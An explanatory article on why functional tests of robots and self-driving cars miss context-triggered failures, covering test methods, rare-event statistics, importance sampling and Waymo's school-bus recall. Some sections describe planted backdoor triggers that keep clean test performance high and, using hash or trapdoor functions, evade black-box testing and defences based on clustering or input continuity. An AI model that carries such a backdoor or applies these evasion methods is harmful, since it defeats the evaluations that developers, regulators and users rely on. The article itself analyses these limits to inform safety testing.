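# Why functional testing misses context-triggered failures in robots and self-driving vehicles

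## What functional tests of robots and self-driving cars measure

A functional performance test runs a robot or vehicle on chosen tasks and checks whether it completes them to a set standard. Makers use these tests to decide whether a machine is ready to ship, buyers use them to compare products, and safety bodies use the results to publish ratings. Some machines pass but then fail every time, or nearly every time, a particular condition is present. This condition, called a contextual trigger, is something in the surroundings, the input or the machine's own state that causes an otherwise correctly working machine to fail.

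A hypothetical warehouse robot carries bins from a packing station to a loading dock. Its maker runs 500 test deliveries on a dry floor with the lights on, and all 500 succeed. The robot tracks its position by counting wheel turns, and it corrects the count whenever its camera detects a marker on the racking. On a wet floor with the lights on, the wheels slip and the count runs ahead of the true distance, but the robot can still use the markers to correct it. In low light the camera misses the markers, but on a dry floor the wheel count is accurate enough alone. On a wet floor in low light, the count is wrong and the camera can't correct it, so the robot turns too early and drives into the racking every time.

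### The parts of a test

The standards body ASTM International publishes a test for vehicles of this sort, the *Standard Test Method for Navigation* (2021). The vehicle drives from a start line to a goal line through aisles marked by walls, laser beams or floor tape. Whoever requests the test sets the criterion for passing a run. Usually the vehicle has to reach the goal without touching anything, but if an obstacle blocks the aisle, the criterion may be that the vehicle stops. The tester repeats the run a set number of times and averages the completion times. Most functional tests likewise have a task, a starting situation, a pass criterion, a number of runs and a reported average.

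Pass criteria are harder to write than they look. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) recall that three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, set the cup down on the table and tip it over. Two of them judged the attempt a failure, and the third judged it a success.

The starting situation matters more for contextual failures. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a review of 247 papers on robot testing, includes the robot's position, map, software, hardware and surrounding environment in the starting situation. A tester deliberately varies a few of these. The rest stay as they happen to be at the time and place of the test, and research papers often don't report them at all, as Kress-Gazit and colleagues complain.

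### From the workbench to the road

The smallest tests check a single component. *Testing Service Robots in the Field* (Ortega, Hochgeschwender and Berger) follows a ten-month test campaign for a disinfection robot whose ultraviolet lamps must turn off when people come near. Some of the engineers' tests covered only the person detector, with the robot standing still and a desk or a wall hiding part of the person. In others, the robot moved, and the largest tests ran the whole disinfection job. Adding one complication at a time makes a fault easier to locate. In the warehouse, though, the wheel counter and the camera would each pass component tests on a dry floor in good light. Those tests would miss the failure, which lies in how the two depend on each other.

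Simulation replaces the robot and its surroundings with software models. It costs little, repeats exactly and puts nobody in danger, which probably explains why it is popular. Chur and colleagues found 43 papers about testing in simulation and 13 about testing in the real world. However, friction, material deformation and sensor noise are hard to model. A simulator that leaves out wheel slip would not reproduce the warehouse robot's failure on a wet floor, however many deliveries it ran.

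Closed-track tests use a real machine in a scene the tester controls. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American body, tests automatic emergency braking for pedestrians this way. It introduced a night-time version in *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022). A car drives at 12 and 25 mph toward an adult dummy crossing the road, or at 25 and 37 mph toward one at the edge of the lane. The pavement is dry, and the ambient light stays below 1 lux, about that of a full moon. The score is based on the average speed reduction over five runs.

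Testers give up most of that control in supervised road driving. A human rides along or watches remotely, ready to step in, while traffic and weather determine what the car encounters. Tesla began its robotaxi pilot in Austin in June 2025 with a safety driver in the passenger seat, according to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026). Waymo, its main rival there, started in a bounded area and expanded it as operating data confirmed that the cars could handle local traffic.

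Researchers who build robot arms rely mostly on standard benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that many groups run to compare scores. *Gated Recursive Self-Improvement for Robot Policies* (2026) uses a typical simulated benchmark with 50 fixed starting states per task, for 500 runs per evaluation. It also adds 1,000 freshly sampled starting states, which is less typical, though these still come from the same set of tasks. Other benchmarks use fewer runs per task. *RoboLab* (2026) uses ten, which leaves an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way on a task that the robot completes half the time. It therefore reports results over all tasks together. This overall score is far more precise, but a robot can do badly on one task without changing it much.

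Regulators combine several of these forms. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, which require evidence from simulation, track tests and real-world trials, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Makers must also monitor their vehicles in service. In March, Japan's representative told the forum that the draft rules relied more on safety management, a documented safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to session notes published by GlobalAutoRegs.

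### How sensor data becomes movement

Where a trigger acts inside the machine depends on how its control system is designed. A traditional self-driving car runs four stages in sequence. Perception uses data from cameras, radar and laser scanners to identify what is nearby and estimate its position and speed. Prediction forecasts where each road user will go over the next several seconds. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control turns them into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. Each stage relies on the output of the one before it, so an early error affects the later stages. If perception misses a pedestrian, prediction doesn't forecast the pedestrian's path, planning doesn't allow for it, and control correctly carries out a bad plan, so prediction, planning and control would all pass their component tests.

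Engineers can replace the whole chain with a single neural network, trained on large amounts of recorded driving, that turns sensor data directly into steering and acceleration. Nebot and Berrio Perez date Tesla's switch to this design to 2024 and argue that it handles unusual situations better because nobody has to write a rule for each one. The equivalent for robot arms is the vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. With these designs, testers lose the hand-over points at which they could check what the system has detected. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that many systems labelled "end-to-end" keep internal stages, which are trained together around the final driving behaviour, so some of these points can remain.

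### Kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is a single condition in the surroundings, and pedestrians' clothing is a well-documented example. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards a dummy crossing the road in the dark. When the dummy wore plain black and the crosswalk was lit at 20 lux, the Mazda CX-5 slowed by 84% on average. The researchers then added reflective strips to the limbs and joints of the black outfit, in a pattern that helps human drivers recognise a person. With the strips, neither the Mazda nor the Honda CR-V slowed at any lighting level. According to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the Honda had earned the second-highest grade, "advanced", in the institute's own night test, where the dummies wear black shirts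 and blue trousers.

Other triggers are combinations of ordinary conditions. The warehouse robot handles a wet floor or low light alone, so a tester who tried each separately would pass the robot on both and miss the failure that occurs when they are combined.

A trigger can also be a state of the machine itself. With the dummy in black on an unlit road, the Honda slowed by 40% when its headlights were on high beam but not at all when they were on low beam.

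The remaining kind is a planted trigger, or backdoor, which is a signal chosen by an attacker. For instance, someone might secretly train the model to make a harmful movement when a particular object is present. The attacker has a strong reason to keep the machine's clean performance high, meaning how well it does when no trigger is present, because a robot that fails its tests won't reach customers. A planted trigger is also harder to find than an accidental one, because the attacker can choose anything, while an accidental trigger falls within the normal range of floors, lights and clothes, so a tester who varies those has some chance of finding it.

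### Telling a contextual failure from other failures

The warehouse robot has no broken part, though an engineer would suspect one first. Its camera and wheel counter work, and replacing them would change nothing. ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, addresses hazards like this, which arise without a broken part. Random errors occur across conditions and may disappear on a second try, whereas a contextual failure returns whenever someone restores the condition that triggers it. A uniformly poor machine performs badly even without the trigger, so an ordinary test exposes it.

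An average success rate can hide failures that depend on the starting conditions. Kress-Gazit and colleagues had two learned controllers fold a shirt from five starting arrangements, five times each. The controllers succeeded in 72% and 80% of runs, which could be mistaken for occasional failures unrelated to the arrangement. But both succeeded every time from three of the arrangements, and most of their failures came from one of the other two. After the laboratory was reorganised, the researchers repeated four of the arrangements with the first controller. It failed in all eight runs, having earlier succeeded in 13 of 20 from those same four. Because the arrangements matched the earlier ones, the likely cause was another change in the room. Without that match, the team might have blamed the drop on bad luck.

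Real cases are seldom as clear-cut as the warehouse example. In the clothing study, the Honda hit the dummy in 84% of all its runs and the Mazda in 88%, so both cars performed poorly at night in general, and the strips were an additional trigger. The strips count as a trigger because the same car often slowed for an outfit without them but slowed less often when they were added. The researchers made at most three runs per condition and could only guess at the mechanism; the strips may have broken the human outline into separate pieces. The third model, a Subaru Forester, avoided the dummy in all but one of 53 runs, so a car of that year could do the task.

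### What 500 passes establish

The warehouse robot's 500 successes in 500 runs are a strong result by the usual standards. The strictest entry in ASTM's table requires 459 runs without a failure before a tester can state, with 99% confidence, that a vehicle succeeds at least 99% of the time. With this result, the robot's maker can rule out a loose wheel, a bad map or a controller that fails one delivery in twenty.

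The statement covers deliveries like the ones in the test. In a companion standard, ASTM (2019) sorts lighting into five levels, floor friction into three, temperature into five and humidity into four. "Dim" means 2 to 99 lux, and a wet floor counts as low friction. These levels make 300 combinations, and the maker tested one. ASTM recommends that testers record the conditions, so a buyer who checked the report could see that nobody had tried a wet floor in dim light. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) explains that for robot hands, support for a claim about unfamiliar objects depends on how many objects the tester tried, however many runs there were. By the same reasoning, the maker has a sample of one for floors and lighting, and more runs under the same conditions would not enlarge it.

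A robot can also have a high average success rate and still fail in a specific context. Suppose the floor is wet and the light is low on one delivery in a thousand, and the robot hits the racking on every such delivery but completes all the others. It then succeeds 99.9% of the time, so the 99% claim is true of the warehouse as a whole. A random sample of 500 deliveries would more likely than not include none of the failures.

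Whether this counts as a defect depends partly on the operational design domain, the conditions in which the maker intends the system to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) lists environment, geography, time of day and road characteristics among the possible limits. If the maker excluded wet floors in dim light, a person or sensor would have to detect when conditions in the warehouse fell outside the domain, and the 500 deliveries did not test that either.

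### What functional tests do well

A functional test is good at finding failures in the conditions its designers include, and manufacturers respond to the results. IIHS began rating pedestrian braking in daylight in 2019. *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) later reported from crash records that cars with the feature had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes overall but no advantage at night on roads without streetlights. IIHS added a night test that August. Of the first 23 vehicles tested, 19 had done well in daylight, but 12 earned only a basic score or no credit in the dark. In separate track tests by the motoring association AAA, night-time avoidance rose from 0% in 2019 to 60% in 2025, according to Carrier Management (2025). Better sensors would have brought some of that improvement anyway, but public night ratings very likely contributed.

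The same responsiveness has a drawback, because standard dummies may encourage makers to design for the dummy. Kidd and Spivey warn of this and recommend that testing organisations vary the dummy's clothes. AAA has since tested the high-visibility clothing that roadside crews wear. At night, the clothing's effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, according to the AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*.

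## How many tests it takes to meet a rare trigger

On one delivery in a thousand, the warehouse robot meets a wet floor in low light and drives into the racking. A tester who samples deliveries at random, over many days and in all weathers, will eventually see that combination. Elementary probability gives the number of runs this is likely to take, which is often impractically large for rare triggers.

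### The chance of missing a trigger

Let ε (epsilon) be the share of test runs in which the trigger is present. A single run misses it with probability 1 − ε. If the runs are independent, the probabilities multiply, so m runs all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^m. In the warehouse ε is 0.001, so 500 random deliveries all miss the trigger with probability 0.999^500, or about 61%.

To plan a test, the tester picks an acceptable chance of missing the trigger, η (eta), and solves (1 − ε)^m = η for m, the number of runs. When ε is small, ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ε, so m ≈ ln(1/η)/ε. For 95% confidence, η is 0.05 and ln(1/η) is about 3, so the test takes about 3/ε runs.

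| Share of runs with the trigger (ε) | Chance that 1,000 runs meet it | Runs for 95% confidence | Runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | 300 | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 300,000 | 460,000 |

If a trigger has a 1 in 10,000 chance (ε) of appearing in each run, a test of 10,000 runs will still miss it 37% of the time.

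A set of tests can be much more likely to meet a rare trigger if the tests' conditions are independent. Suppose another robot fails on any wet floor, and the floor is wet all day on one day in a hundred. If its maker runs 500 deliveries on a single day, they all take place on the same wet or dry floor, so the test has a 99% chance of missing the trigger. Running one delivery a day for 500 days would reduce that chance to less than 1%.

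The formula also assumes that one encounter with the trigger is enough to reveal the failure. If the machine fails in only half of its encounters, or the pass criterion detects only half of the failures, the tester needs twice as many runs.

### The rule of three

Makers usually have the reverse problem. They have finished n runs without a failure and want to know how high the failure rate, p, could still be. The chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which n clean runs would have only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives np ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

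The bound for deliveries like the warehouse robot's 500 clean ones is 3/500, or 0.6%. ASTM's figure of 459 runs comes from the same equation with 1% in place of 5%, since 0.99^459 is about 0.01.

### Miles on the road and hours in the air

The best-known use of this arithmetic is *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), which calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death would raise the distance to roughly 435 million miles. To have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion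 miles, which would take about 500 years. By the end of 2015, Google's whole fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

Google's project became Waymo, which reports driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, so the distance no longer looks unrealistic. That is plenty of data for events more common than deaths. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

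But the figure of 275 million miles is for average driving. When Kalra and Paddock's report appeared, the software engineer Martyn Thomas wrote to a mailing list for safety specialists that the miles count only if they are driven "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers' miles (Thomas, 2016, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*). Waymo acknowledges that the cities behind its figures have no appreciable snowfall, so snow is missing from both its own data and the human comparison. For snow, ε is practically zero and the miss probability is practically 1, however many miles the cars drive in those cities.

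Another objection is that developers don't start from ignorance. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, by a researcher who has reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem, argues that developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, and that they should ask how much the driving adds to the confidence they already have. This approach is more realistic and can lower the mileage required, but its conclusion depends heavily on the earlier confidence, and the researcher concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

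Aircraft engineers had met this problem decades earlier. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that software doesn't wear out. Its faults are present from the start, and it fails when an input sets one off, much as a contextual trigger does. Life-critical systems were typically required to have a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission, which implies an average of 10 billion hours between failures. With 10,000 copies running at once, a tester would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

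Functional testing still takes too long if programmers repair bugs as they appear. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to below 0.1% as programmers removed bugs. But the remaining bugs were rarer and took longer to find. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last of them would take 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

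Computing is far cheaper now, and by the same arithmetic, a million simulated copies would produce a first failure in a little over a year on average. That helps only if the simulator includes the trigger and there is a way to check every output. Butler and Finelli warned that checking an output often takes longer than producing it.

### A trigger that is rare in testing and common in use

Everything so far assumes that tests and real use involve the same mix of conditions. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, drops that assumption. "Black-box" means that the tester sees only the system's inputs and outputs. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow, but which encounters snow on nearly every trip because its owner lives in a snowy region.

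Srivastava defines the trigger as present in at most a share ε of test inputs and at least a share δ (delta) of the inputs in use. Every outcome gets a loss between 0 and 1, where 1 is the worst. L is the difference between the average loss with the trigger and the average loss without it. The tester wants to estimate the average loss in use, called the deployment risk. Srivastava also assumes that the unsafe system behaves exactly like a safe one whenever the trigger is absent, so the tester can't tell them apart from tests without the trigger.

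Now suppose that a tester draws m inputs at random from the test conditions and estimates the deployment risk by any method at all. Srivastava proves that, for either the safe system or the unsafe one, the estimate will be wrong on average by at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

Suppose two cars drive identically on clear roads, but the first handles snow and the second fails on every snowy trip, so L is 1. Snow is present on 1 in 10,000 test drives and on 40% of the owner's trips, so the true risk is 0 for the first car and 40% for the second. After 1,000 test drives, the bound is (0.4 × 1/4) × 0.905, or about 9 percentage points. After 30,000, it drops to about half a percentage point.

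The reasoning behind the bound is fairly simple. Nine times in ten, the tester sees no snow, has the same results for both cars and must give both the same estimate. An estimate of 20% is 20 points wrong for each car, and any other estimate is further out for one of them. (This argument would support a bound of 18 points. The proof settles for half of that because it counts an error only when the estimate falls on the wrong side of the midpoint.)

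Most of this is the ordinary miss probability. Srivastava adds δ, which measures how serious a miss is. If snow were as common in the tests as in the owner's driving, ten test drives would miss it only 0.6% of the time.

An adaptive tester uses each result to decide what to try next. To cover this case, Srivastava uses a hash function, a formula whose outputs look random, to spread the trigger over a share ε of all possible inputs. Inputs that resemble a trigger are then no more likely to be triggers than any others, so earlier results don't help the tester choose. Whatever the tester's strategy, the probability of finding a trigger in m tries is at most mε. The average error in the worst case is therefore at least (εL/4)(1 − mε).

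The cryptographic result uses a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Each input to the system has two parts, such as a scene and a code, and the system misbehaves only when the function turns the code into the scene. If both parts are 128 bits long, a random pair matches about once in 3 × 10^38 tries. Someone with the key can compute a matching code for every scene, so the trigger is almost never present in testing and always present in use. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a tester without the key can't do noticeably better than guess whether the system is safe, even with a very large but realistic amount of computing power.

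### What the bounds mean for real machines

The adaptive bound is much smaller than the passive one when ε is small. With 1,000 tests and the snow example's ε and L, it is about 0.002 percentage points, compared with 9 for the passive bound. The hash function spreads the triggers evenly over all inputs, so on average they are as rare in use as in testing, which leaves little risk to underestimate. Srivastava acknowledges that this construction can't produce a trigger that is rare in tests and common in use. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that an adaptive tester would miss snow, and one who suspects that snow is a trigger can arrange to test in it.

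The cryptographic result does produce a large gap between ε and δ, but it requires an attacker who holds the key and inserts a matching code into every input. This can't happen through weather, and with a car the attacker would presumably need control over part of the sensor data. The tester must also be unable to compute the function forwards. Otherwise the tester could pick any code, compute the matching scene and set off the trigger on the first try.

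Real triggers usually have structure that a tester can guess at. Kidd and Spivey needed only a few runs to see the effect of reflective strips because they chose the strips deliberately. Testing random clothing from a department store would have taken far longer. Some defences against planted triggers also rely on structure, for instance by looking for inputs that form a separate cluster inside the neural network or by checking whether small changes to an input change the output. Srivastava's hash trigger evades these defences because it forms no cluster and has no continuity between similar inputs. An attacker who wants a physical object to work from several angles and distances can't scatter the triggering inputs so freely.

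The assumption of identical behaviour away from the trigger is also a strong one. A car that fails in snow may well brake late in slush or lose the lane markings in heavy rain, and an alert tester would investigate. Srivastava says that the bounds concern worst cases and don't show that typical trained models behave this way.

The passive bound still fairly describes the common practice of testing in whatever conditions come along and then applying the result elsewhere. Srivastava suggests getting around the bound with a probe, which detects from the network's activity whether the trigger has switched it into its unsafe mode. But someone would first have to build a probe that can detect a mode nobody has yet seen. The calculation also requires a sample of inputs from actual use, and in the snow example, a tester with such a sample would already have plenty of snowy inputs to test with.

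### Testing dangerous conditions more often

The main reply to the sampling argument is that testers don't have to sample conditions at their natural rate. With importance sampling, they run dangerous conditions more often than they occur in real use, then correct for this by weighting each result by the probability of its conditions in real use divided by their probability in the test.

In the warehouse, a tester could run 50 deliveries on a wet floor in low light and 50 in other conditions. Wet floors in low light make up 0.1% of real deliveries but 50% of the test, so each result from those conditions has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. All 50 of those deliveries fail and the other 50 succeed, so the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002/100, or 0.1%, which is correct. According to *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019), ordinary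 random sampling would need ten million runs to estimate a probability of that size to within 1% of its value.

Researchers have applied the method to self-driving cars for about a decade. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) used it to simulate other cars cutting in. More recently, Dietrich and colleagues combined it with a search for the failures. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes how they first use a statistical model to estimate where safe behaviour ends, then run most of their tests near that boundary. On both a simulated cruise control and a simulated drone, this gave less variable estimates and tighter upper bounds on the failure probability than random testing did.

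The tester has to know beforehand how often the dangerous conditions occur in use, because the weights depend on it. If wet floors in low light make up 1% of deliveries, the estimate of 0.1% is too low by a factor of ten, and more runs will not correct it. For accidental triggers, weather records and traffic counts can often supply the frequency of each condition on its own, but the frequency of a combination is harder to find.

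The tester also needs to know roughly where all the failures are. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) requires that everything that can happen in use have some chance of occurring in the test. It adds that a perfect choice of test conditions would eliminate sampling error, but that making this choice would require already knowing the failure probability. In practice, a small chance of occurring in the test isn't enough. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) recommends concentrating tests around the most likely scenario in each separate region of failure, so that every region is tested.

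*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves that leaving out one trigger can make the estimated failure probability far too low. The theorem covers, for example, a drone that crashes when a sideways gust exceeds 4 standard deviations from the left or 3.5 from the right. If gusts follow a bell curve centred on zero, the true crash probability is about 26 in 100,000. A tester who knows only about the left-hand gusts centres the tests on a gust of 4 standard deviations from the left. Virtually none of the tests then includes a strong gust from the right, and the estimate settles at about 3 in 100,000, roughly an eighth of the true value. The results also agree well with each other, so the usual check on the size of the error does not reveal the problem.

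Arief and colleagues address this problem by training a classifier that deliberately overestimates the failure region, and by reporting an upper bound on the failure probability instead of a single estimate. The guarantee assumes that if a set of conditions causes a failure, making any of them worse will still cause one. That is reasonable for following distance or braking speed, but it would have misled someone testing pedestrian detection, since most people would expect reflective strips to make a pedestrian easier to detect.

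A more modest protection is to keep part of the test at the natural rate, as Dietrich and colleagues do in what they call a defensive mixture. This stops a failure in an unexpected place from receiving an enormous weight and distorting the estimate, but it doesn't make that failure easier to meet. If half of the runs stay ordinary and the targeted half never includes a trigger with an ε of 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 60,000 runs to meet it with 95% confidence, twice as many as with plain random testing. DNV says the resulting guarantee also depends on a realistic simulator and the right frequencies. An automated search can supply some of the failure regions, but it can miss others.

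When an attacker has planted a trigger, the tester usually doesn't know which object in front of the camera will cause the failure, and can't use weather records or traffic counts to estimate how likely the attacker is to use that object. It might be absent for a year and then appear on every delivery in a single afternoon.

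## Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses

A stopped school bus is a far more ordinary trigger than an object chosen by an attacker, and a large fleet will meet one on almost any school day. In Texas, drivers approaching a bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out (a hinged stop sign on the bus's side) must stop and stay stopped. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses, then drove past them while the signals were still active.

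Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all owned by Waymo. None had to visit a garage, and Waymo had already replaced their software when it filed the report.

### An old feature and a new forecast

Waymo's cars already had features that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. If the software calculated that the car was in such a vehicle's way, the car moved on. Moving on is useful when a robotaxi is stopped in front of a city bus that needs to pull out, but it is illegal and dangerous beside a school bus that is loading children.

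On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. The software sometimes classified a robotaxi waiting for a school bus as an obstacle to that bus or to another priority vehicle. The robotaxi then set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or pulled in its arm. Waymo doesn't say which predictions changed, but predicting that the bus was about to leave would have this effect, because a stationary bus doesn't need the road ahead until it moves.

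The priority features had not caused this behaviour before the August release, and the new prediction method may have been more accurate than the old one for traffic as a whole. A component test of prediction compares forecasts with what road users went on to do, and a few wrong forecasts about stationary buses would barely affect the average. A component test of the priority features checks that the car gets out of a bus's way, which it did. As with the warehouse robot's camera and wheel counter, the failure came from how two parts worked together. The warehouse robot had its fault from the start, but Waymo's cars acquired theirs when engineers changed the prediction method and left the priority features alone.

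A test of the whole car beside a stopped school bus could have exposed the problem if it ran long enough. Many of these cars did slow down or stop, so if the test only required the car to stop for the bus, a tester could have recorded a pass and ended the run before the car moved off. Waymo's form doesn't describe how the company tested the August release, so it is unclear whether the tests left out this situation, ended too early or failed to reproduce the faulty prediction.

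### From the first event to the recall

Most of the fleet received the new software in mid-September. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus retracted its stop arm. Waymo detected this while monitoring its cars in service and later identified it as the first known case of the fault.

That month in Atlanta, a driverless Waymo car stopped for a school bus and then steered around the front of it. According to NHTSA, the car passed close to students getting off on the right side, then drove down the left side past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation, PE25013, on 17 October.

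By then, Waymo's engineers were examining a rise in the rate at which its cars passed school buses, and they found the cause in October. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next scheduled release. The fix passed validation, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes getting out of another vehicle's way over staying still for a school bus.

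Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all from between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions. It also pointed out that the sensors and software for detecting pedestrians still worked as the cars passed the buses. That reduces the danger, but a car's sensors, like a human driver, may not detect a child stepping out from behind a bus until the last moment.

The school district in Austin, Texas, counted more violations. In a letter to Waymo on 20 November, Austin ISD (2025) listed 19 since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating in Austin during the hours when buses carry students. Waymo declined, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

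Waymo's count of 12 includes only citations that it had traced to this one fault, while the district's count of 19 violations includes every pass its bus cameras recorded. Some of the other violations may have had different causes, or may not yet have led to a citation when Waymo counted.

Five of the 19 violations came after 5 November, when Waymo had written to the district that software updates were in place. They are weak evidence against the fix, because some of the cars were still waiting for it until 17 November. Later violations are harder to explain this way. The district put the total at 20 on 1 December, according to The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers*, and at 24 by the middle of January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. (Education Week (2026) gives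 the January total as 23.)

Five more violations in eight weeks is about 0.6 a week, less than half the earlier average. School holidays account for part of the drop, and the numbers are small. Still, the fix probably prevented some violations, though clearly not all.

### What a software update does to old test results

Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, all before the August software was released. NHTSA reported that they were adding about two million miles a week. At that rate, even if every car had received the software on the day of its release, the fleet would have driven only about 9 million miles with it by 22 September, when the first known event occurred.

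If test results count only for the software version that produced them, the mileage problem from Kalra and Paddock's calculation becomes much worse. Waymo began to replace the August software after 11 weeks, so at two million miles a week, it drove at most 22 million miles in that time. By the rule of three, 22 million miles without a death can show only that the death rate is below about 14 per 100 million miles, more than 12 times the human rate in that calculation. The 275 million miles needed to show that the software matches human drivers would have taken more than two and a half years with the same version.

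Engineers can still carry an old test result over to a new software version if they have good reason to think the update doesn't affect the behaviour they tested. Successive versions share most of their code, and a change to route planning, for example, is unlikely to affect how the car brakes for a pedestrian.

In the August release, the priority features behaved differently because the predictions they used had changed. An engineer who looked only for changes to those features, or to the rules for school buses, might have found none and wrongly concluded that the old results still held.

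Regression testing, which means rerunning the old tests on every new version, avoids much of this problem, and simulation makes it practical to do often. But it can find a new fault only in situations that the tests include, and nobody has much reason to write a test for a combination that has never caused trouble.

The November fix was a new version that needed testing, and Waymo doesn't say how it was validated. The obvious approach would be to replay the recorded incidents and check that the car now stays where it is. Passing that test would be good evidence that the priority features no longer make a waiting car start moving. It would provide little evidence about whether the car might pass a school bus for some other reason, because the recordings would all show the original fault.

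### Seven buses in a car park

In early December, Austin's school district offered Waymo its buses and a car park for further tests. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's head of transportation, told School Transportation News that Waymo brought two cars and the district provided seven buses from different manufacturers. The session lasted four hours, and the district's staff did whatever Waymo asked. He didn't say how many times the cars approached a bus or whether either car failed to stay stopped, but he said Waymo's cars committed "another two or three violations" afterwards.

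Using several makes of bus was sensible, because school buses don't all look alike and their lights may flash in different patterns. Waymo was still working with the district in March to study stop-arm lighting patterns, according to School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). That suggests the company suspected its cars had trouble recognising the signals, which would be a different problem from the one in the recall.

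A four-hour session can easily miss an occasional failure. If each car approached a bus every five minutes, there would be 96 approaches in total. If the cars failed on one approach in a hundred, the chance of observing no failures would be 38%.

A car park also lacks the lanes and through traffic that surround a bus on the road. The original fault depended on predictions about the bus and other priority vehicles, and those predictions could easily differ in a car park. Waymo could have staged some traffic with the two cars and spare buses, but it would have needed to know which arrangement to stage.

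### A wrong answer from Michigan

The violation on 12 January 2026 is the best documented of those that followed the fix. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal body that investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Shortly before 8 a.m., a bus stopped on a four-lane street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

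An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars but doesn't steer them: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, but nobody was hurt.

School Bus Fleet reported in its headline that the NTSB had determined human error to be the cause, but the NTSB was still investigating the probable cause when it published its account. The assistant's wrong answer clearly played a part, and so did the software. It had stopped the car correctly but apparently couldn't determine whether the signals were on, even though the light was good and the red lights were flashing. It then accepted the assistant's answer over whatever its own sensors were detecting.

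A test of the driving software alone would not reveal this failure, because the tester has to either leave out the assistant or supply the assistant's answer. Without an assistant, the car presumably waits, which is correct beside a stopped school bus, and it also waits if the tester supplies the correct answer. The car passes in both cases, and a tester might even give it credit for asking when it was unsure. The failure can appear only if the test includes a wrong answer or a real person who could give one.

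For that reason, the system under test should include the assistants, the images they receive, the connection delay and the wording of the questions. The question in this case covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so "no" could have meant that the assistant saw no school bus or saw one with its signals off. The NTSB's account doesn't cover what the assistant could see or how long the answer took.

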